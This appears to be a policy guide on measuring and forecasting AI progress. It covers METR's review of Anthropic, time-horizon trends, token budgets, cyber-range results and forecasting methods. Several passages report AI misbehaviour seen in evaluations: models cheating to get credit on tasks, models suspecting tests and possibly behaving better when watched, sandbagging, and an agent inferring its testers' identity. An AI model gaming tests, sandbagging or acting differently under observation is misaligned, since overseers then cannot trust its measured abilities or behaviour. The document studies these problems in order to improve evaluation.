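A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows as before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because researchers use up the easier ideas first.

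*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the 80% figure. In its model, the rate of progress in methods is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. Doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour if C is fixed, but only twice as much if C also doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives because outsiders cannot see how much it spent on experiments. If computing power did drive much of the acceleration, policies that limit it would slow research more than METR's figure suggests.

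Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in words quoted by Brinsa. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

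Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, but it applies less strongly to a government. Officials with the right clearance are not building a rival model, although they could leak. A strategic awareness team should ask to read the unredacted report, on the company's premises if necessary, and look closely at the evidence on bottlenecks. METR found none that would clearly stop a further acceleration, but the analysis behind that conclusion is not public.

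### The dispute over the August risk report

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. It was less certain in a confidential version, which METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

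The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

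METR published its review 113 days after the mid-July date. For most of that time, anyone outside Anthropic who relied on public documents would have believed the company was clearly below two.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier report more strongly, finding in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. By August the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. As tests stop being useful, companies have to rely more on surveys and internal measurements, which are harder for outsiders to check.

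### Voluntary and compulsory access

Voluntary access can start quickly. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. By mid-October, six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A law giving the same access would have taken much longer. Willing staff can also explain what a measurement means and mention evidence an inspector would not have known to request. Under a legal demand, lawyers are more likely to write the answers and to address only what the inspector asked.

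But a company can withdraw voluntary access, as Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims depend on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Commercial incentives add to the problem, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

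METR's published criticisms of Anthropic show that an evaluator can judge a company independently without having any power over it, but not that the arrangement would survive a finding that threatened a major product. Voluntary access also leaves out companies that refuse to grant it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into American law. His outline also included risk assessments, testing and auditing, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. He had earlier compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is stronger if the law backs the evaluators, because bank supervisors have the state's authority behind them. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and whether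 officials can read what the company redacts. Rules based on what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than they would cost Anthropic.

Compulsory disclosure could be narrower. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. For every company it covered, such a rule would have addressed the question METR was investigating.

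The European Union already has compulsory powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. A provider that supplies false information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training, which can give officials notice before a release.

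The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties. The Commission can then open an evaluation, but the panel first needs enough evidence to justify the alert.

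The EU's powers are weakest for models that companies use only internally. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the Act's legal provisions, excludes models used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A developer could argue that an internal research model therefore falls outside the law, but the Commission could reply that a model used to build the next product is essential to providing it.

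Britain still depends on AI companies' consent for access to their models. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. More than two years later, AISI still had no legal power to demand access to a model.

Critics of this arrangement argue that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. A company can decide which version of a model AISI tests and how long AISI has to test it, and the institute has a reason to avoid publishing anything that would lead the company to withhold its next model. Supporters reply that the arrangement has worked, giving AISI early tests and some access to development methods without any law. The White House requested the 17-day interruption, which was AISI's clearest loss of access. Under a British law, American companies would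 have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and they might well have obeyed their own.

The reply is convincing about the past but less so about the future, because a company has the most reason to withhold evidence when the evidence is worst. A sensible arrangement would combine legal requirements with voluntary cooperation. The law would require every frontier company to provide notice of large training runs, internal test results, the date when staff begin using a new model, and prompt incident reports. Companies could choose to share more, and testers would keep some access if relations broke down.

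### The minimum evidence for a trend

Before telling a minister that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, a team should have all of the following:

- A named measure and a description of the tasks behind it. "Twice as fast on well-specified tasks" is a different claim from "twice as fast".
- Results from several models on each side of any claimed change, with comparable tools, prompting and computing budgets. A single impressive model may be a one-off jump.
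- The date when each model first came into use inside the company, or a clear statement that the team has only release dates.
- The range of estimates under other reasonable methods, as well as the statistical margin of error.
- A second source that the same company does not control, such as AISI's own tests or public benchmarks. If the sources disagree, the minister should hear about it.
- A list of what is missing, including redactions, untested models and companies that did not take part, and the name of whoever decided what the team could see.
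- The date of the newest data, and an estimate of how far the frontier has moved since.

A team that lacks some of these can still report a single result, such as a model completing a simulated attack for the first time, but it should not call that result a trend.

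## Turning test results into a trend

To measure how fast AI is improving, a team has to put results from many models on one curve, and percentage scores are a poor basis for that. Suppose the best model solves 10% of a set of hacking puzzles one year and 50% two years later. The later model is better, but not necessarily five times better, because the extra puzzles it solved may be slightly harder than the others or much harder. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes this objection to benchmarks in general. If scores can only rank models, they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

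The time horizon avoids part of the problem by measuring tasks in hours of human work, so it is meaningful to say that it has doubled. Some of the objection still applies, because an attacker might gain little when models move from one-hour to two-hour tasks and a great deal when they move from two-hour to four-hour tasks.

### From scores to a curve

Testers start with tasks that have a clear result and take anywhere from minutes to many hours, then time skilled people on them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. AISI did the same for over a third of its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It used experts' estimates for the rest.

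Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times, and the testers fit a curve to its success rate at each length. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with H = 2 hours and β = 1. It has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β stays the same from one generation of models to the next, the two horizons keep that ratio and double at the same rate.

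For the trend, analysts plot each horizon against the model's release date, keep the models that were the best available at the time, and fit

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. In logarithms this is a straight line, log2 H = log2 H0 + t/d, so the slope gives the doubling time directly. A slope of one eighth of a doubling per month means d = 8.

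The shaded band on such a chart usually comes from bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and attempts in the sample. AISI's analysts draw tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, and do the same with the attempts on each task. They then recalculate the horizon. After 1,000 rounds of this, the middle 95% of the results form the outer band and the middle half form the inner one.

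Such a band leaves out errors that affect every sample alike, such as human times that are consistently too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to see how much the human times mattered. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task. Counting failed attempts too raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, because the successful times alone understated how hard the tasks were. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon might really be as short as 52 minutes or as long as 4.6 hours.

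The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if every human time in the formula is wrong by the same factor, H0 changes by that factor and d stays the same. A government can therefore trust the pace more than the level. But the estimated pace would also be off if METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder tasks, since long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

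AISI tested a different weakness, the small number of models behind its curve. When it left out one model at a time, its doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range still matters to a planner, because it means growth of about five to nearly eight times a year.

### Doubling times of eight, five and 3.6 months

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the British baseline. It combines tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed 50% on average, and one model had completed tasks that typically call for more than ten years' experience. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

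The report also tracked the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, which rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled about every eight months. It called that doubling time an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. The estimate is consistent with the reported rise. Thirty months at that pace is 3.75 doublings, which would increase a five-minute task length about 13.5 times, to 67 minutes.

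Later estimates were shorter. AISI published a figure of 4.7 months in May 2026, and METR published one of 3.6 months in November.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Cyber | 50% | About eight months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, May 2026 | Cyber, with a limit on computing | 80% | About five months | 5.3 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |

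Over two years, the same doubling times give 8-fold, 28-fold and about 100-fold growth. Even rounding a doubling time from 4.7 months to five lowers yearly growth from 5.9-fold to 5.3-fold.

The three estimates of eight, five and 3.6 months are not directly comparable, so they don't show how much progress has sped up. METR's tasks are mostly software development, which overlaps with hacking but is broader. AISI's eight-month figure covers growth since early 2023, while its later one starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If progress sped up around then, a curve that includes the slower years will have a longer doubling time even if both curves use the same recent results. For the Trends Report, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of task length, but by May it had timed people on many of the tasks.

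The difference in success rates probably matters less. In November 2025, AI Security Institute analysts found a doubling time of eight months at both the 50% and 80% success rates, as the logistic formula predicts when β is steady. They also recalculated METR's trend at 80%, using models released since late 2024, and got 4.2 months, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. On that closer comparison, the two organisations' estimates differed by only about half a month.

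A third group, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, found a somewhat slower pace. It used METR's method with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber skills since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A doubling time of 5.7 months means growth of a little over fourfold a year, so the estimates for recent models range from about fourfold to tenfold a year. An official could rely on that range more safely than on any single estimate.

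Changing the tasks can also change the trend, even without any new model. At the start of 2026, METR added longer tasks to its collection and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* pointed out that these changes made METR's estimates of the rate of progress much higher. A team that revises its tests should recalculate the old results on the new tasks before it announces an acceleration.

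### The computing budget

Testers have to decide when to stop a model that is still working on a task. They usually set the limit in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that a higher limit changes how able a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move.

AISI ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with different token budgets. Success rates rose by up to 25% with larger budgets, most in cyber and software tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The number of tokens a model needed grew with the time the task would take a human expert, so a fixed limit penalises a model most on the longest tasks, which determine its time horizon.

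Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the token limit distorts the measured pace of progress. For example, an older model might have a one-hour horizon under a low limit and a 90-minute horizon under a high one, while a model released a year later has horizons of four hours and twelve hours. Under the low limit, the horizon has grown fourfold, a doubling time of six months. Under the high limit, it has grown eightfold, a doubling time of four months.

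AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months comes from tests with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. It kept the lower limit in the time-horizon tests to make results comparable over time, and because without it the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, concluded that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

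In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) said that if extra spending barely changes a model's score, testers can report the score alone, provided the budget was reasonable. If extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to account for spending. For a government, this suggests two sets of tests. One would use the same budget every year to measure the trend. The other would use as large a budget as a well-funded attacker might, to find out what the latest model can do. The second set costs more, so a small team could reserve it for models that depart from the trend in the first set.

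The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a scaffold, causes a similar problem. In late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on one software benchmark by almost 40% over a basic set-up, according to the Trends Report. The gap had since narrowed, perhaps because the models were close to the benchmark's maximum score.

### Tests that become too easy

Researchers can use a logistic curve to estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it succeeds at every task in the collection, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, because an estimate of twenty hours fits the data about as well as one of two hundred.

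AISI had nearly reached that point by May 2026. Only six tasks in its narrow suite took a person eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI could see that both models were well above its earlier trend, but not whether a faster trend had begun.

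METR had the same difficulty a few months earlier because most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figures for two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two central estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the bottom of the interval implies about two and a half years and the top implies three weeks. Results from two models on a nearly exhausted test are therefore not enough to infer a pace.

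Other benchmarks also have little or no room left to measure improvement. OpenAI reported in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*) that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test).

Testers can write harder tests, but these become more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of timing two people on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece. This would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design of the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would go from 32-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks in less time than it might take to recruit the specialists.

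In its November update, METR added some tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities they track were getting harder to measure. After the best models have beaten a test, teams can still use it to track weaker models, including open-weight ones.

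A high score can also come from cheating, where a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A team that counts those successes will overstate what models can do, and if newer models cheat more, it will also overstate the pace of progress. But some forms of cheating require real hacking skill, so testers can't treat every case as a failure. They have to read the record of what the model did, at least for the results that affect the trend, and AISI has published tools that help with this.

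### From the test to real use

Much of the work on narrow cyber tasks resembles "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these contests are simpler than real attacks and rarely include the monitoring that a defended network would have. AISI therefore built more realistic tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools. In these, a model must plan a long attack and recover from its mistakes.

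Ranges are more realistic but produce less data. AISI had only two in May 2026, too few to estimate a time horizon, so the trend came from the less realistic tests. Governments often have to choose between a precise trend in something slightly different from the danger they care about and a few results that are closer to that danger but hard to turn into a trend.

The same problem limits METR's measure. Most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on work where success is a matter of judgement. METR included some tasks that require judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. So tenfold yearly growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete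 is weak evidence about how quickly it will improve at choosing a research direction, for example, or running a fraud that depends on reading people well.

In biology, AISI has tried to narrow the gap by measuring how much a model helps a person. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for the group with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI also had laboratory staff carry out some of the procedures that models wrote, to check that its scoring was accurate. This is better evidence about misuse than an exam score, though writing a procedure is easier than following one. Such studies need many human volunteers, so a team can't repeat them for every new model.

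### Models that suspect a test

Tests work best when a model behaves as it would in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of this suspicion in the reasoning the model writes as it works. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

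Models can find clues in the test environment. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is most damaging to tests of what it tends to do. A model that breaks rules in ordinary work might follow them when it suspects a test. If each generation is more suspicious than the last, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall year after year, suggesting improvement, while behaviour in real use stayed the same or got worse.

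Sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can, could distort the results of ability tests. In 2025, the Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, and that AISI had no evidence of their doing it spontaneously. Models have become far more capable since. If newer models sandbag more, their dangerous skills will seem to be growing more slowly than they are. AISI has run an auditing game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

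A model may say it suspects a test without changing its behaviour, or notice the test without saying so. Testers can vary the clues that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, or compare test results with records of real use. Until those checks improve, a team should treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than bad behaviour. It should also treat success at a dangerous task as stronger evidence than failure, because a model that completed a simulated attack without cheating must have been able to do it.

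### Reading one striking result

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. The result was dramatic and easy to misread, so it makes a good exercise in interpreting test results.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find. The network has three separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research use, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine to detect attacks.

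Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
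|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in AISI's computers cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. Its typical run took about three times as long. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate in this set-up is above about 78%. That is enough to worry a defender, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds.

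Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Some coverage compared the five months people took to build the network with the five hours the model took to break into it. These are different tasks, and no human attackers tried the range for comparison.

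The models had several advantages that a real attacker might not have:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking.
- No security staff were watching the network, and nobody responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation.
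- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on its edge.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted. They could, and the router mistake doesn't change that, since the models still had to discover what it allowed and get from there to the administrator's password. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. But because of the mistake, the test shows much less about breaking into a network from outside than about taking one over from a foothold inside. The finding is still serious, because real attackers often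 get a foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password.

The test does not show whether the models could have escaped notice. A 15-hour run gives a good security team time to react, if it detects the attack. Another evaluator's results suggest that detection may have held up better than other defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave the model 100% for simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% for evading detection, compared with 51%. If those scores carry over to real networks, the models' ability to attack has been improving much more than their ability to hide, and an organisation with a limited budget should pay close attention to its monitoring.

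Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not manage to attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's result. The two evaluators attacked different systems, and Zero Energy, though hardened, lacked some protections and recent updates. Their token budgets may also have differed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. A minister should hear about both results, because the label "hardened" is not enough to show which target was more like a particular hospital or bank.

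The range also differs from most organisations' networks. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. Real networks tend to have old, forgotten systems that Zero Energy lacked, and many are less carefully secured.

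The result adds less to the trend than it appears to. AISI has not timed people on Zero Energy, so the range cannot be placed on a time-horizon curve, and the institute could not say how much harder Zero Energy was than the range that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. A jump from no successes to all successes can also exaggerate the change in skill. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete it about 74% of the time. AISI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

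The result still isn't reassuring for defenders, because a modest improvement that turns failure into success is as bad for them as a large one. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have helped the models. At a median of $168 a run, an attacker with unrestricted access could afford to try hundreds of networks. Eventually, a comparable open-weight model would let attackers do this without anyone's permission.

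AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. If models succeed only from the inside, organisations will have reason to concentrate on guarding against stolen passwords and limiting what an intruder can reach. If they also succeed from the outside, a well-configured but unmonitored network will be much harder to defend than its owners now assume.

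## Projecting where capabilities may go

Forecasters use four main methods to project AI capabilities. They can extend a measured trend, model the inputs to AI development, pool people's judgement or write scenarios. Each method depends on a different assumption, so a team that uses several has a better chance of noticing when one has failed.

### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, an analyst projects the latest level to a future date using the doubling time, then repeats the calculation with other plausible rates to get a range. In January 2026, Cotra used this method to forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up recently,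 Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

By March, after one new model reached about twelve hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. It may have been better than Cotra thought. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the best public models at up to 27 hours, well within Cotra's range, although their estimate used a new and harder set of tasks.

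The projection depends heavily on where the analyst starts the trend. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 197 days for its whole record but 131 days for models released since 2023. Over the 13 months to the end of 2026, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 20 hours at the first rate and 40 at the second.

An error in the starting level affects a projection less than an error in the doubling time. METR (2026) reported in March that its choice of tasks alone often left a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size moves a projected date by one doubling time, which is under four months at recent rates. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the analyst looks.

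The method fails when whatever drove past growth runs out. For example, developers have rapidly increased the computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The amount can grow quickly from a small base, but not once it takes up much of a developer's total computing. For this reason, some analysts expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

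### Modelling the inputs

Analysts who model the inputs try to explain growth as well as project it. They estimate how fast money and chip supplies will let training compute grow, and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying the two gives the growth of "effective compute". They then estimate how much effective compute a capability requires and when developers will have that much.

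In an example with invented numbers, training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive in 2.8 years, or in 3.9 years if a chip shortage cut the growth of training compute to twofold a year. If the capability turned out to need 10,000 times today's effective compute, it would arrive in 3.7 years even without a shortage.

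The effective compute required is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has built the system in question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that approach. They did not know which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be.

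They added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They prefer the second, which extrapolates the growth of the engineers' extra speed. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has an extra speed of 0.5. As that doubles to 1, then 2, then 4, the engineer works two, then three, then five times as fast.

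Input models fail when the assumed link between inputs and capability is wrong. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

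### Pooling judgement

A team can also combine forecasts from many people. It writes questions with clear answers and a date for settling them, collects the forecasts separately so that people do not copy one another, and takes the median or gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of this kind, which includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions. According to Gizmodo, the panel expected superintelligence to take much longer than AI companies had promised.

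Pooling works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. If each forecaster's typical error is σ and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 forecasts cuts the error by 90% if the forecasters' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the error by only 29%, and adding more people barely helps. People who forecast AI progress probably share errors, since they read the same papers and look at the same charts. AI researchers know the technology but may have no particular skill at forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but may not know the technology well.

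AI systems now make forecasts too. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

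On a separate test, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that many of the questions could be settled from sports databases or climate records, unlike the new situations that decision-makers ask about. It added that the bots might be reusing prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus settled its summer questions within months, so doing well on them is only modest evidence of skill at predicting AI several years ahead.

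A government could use bots to update hundreds of forecasts overnight. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a similar system for catastrophic risks, a dashboard that combines several models' forecasts. People disagree widely about those risks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

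### Writing scenarios

Scenarios are descriptions of several possible futures, which officials use to test their plans. The most detailed recent official set is GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science developed with AISI and DSIT and published in June. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and hard to predict:

- how capable AI becomes
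- how widely companies and countries share in developing and using it
- whether it stays under control and out of attackers' hands
- how much people use it
- whether it replaces workers
- whether countries cooperate

GO-Science rated each uncertainty from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are plausible extremes for 2030. Even a capability rating of 1 means AI that is substantially better than in mid-2026.

The method dates from 2023, when GO-Science worked with more than 70 experts on an earlier set of scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. GO-Science removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, GO-Science treated job losses separately from the use of AI, rewrote all the evidence and added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

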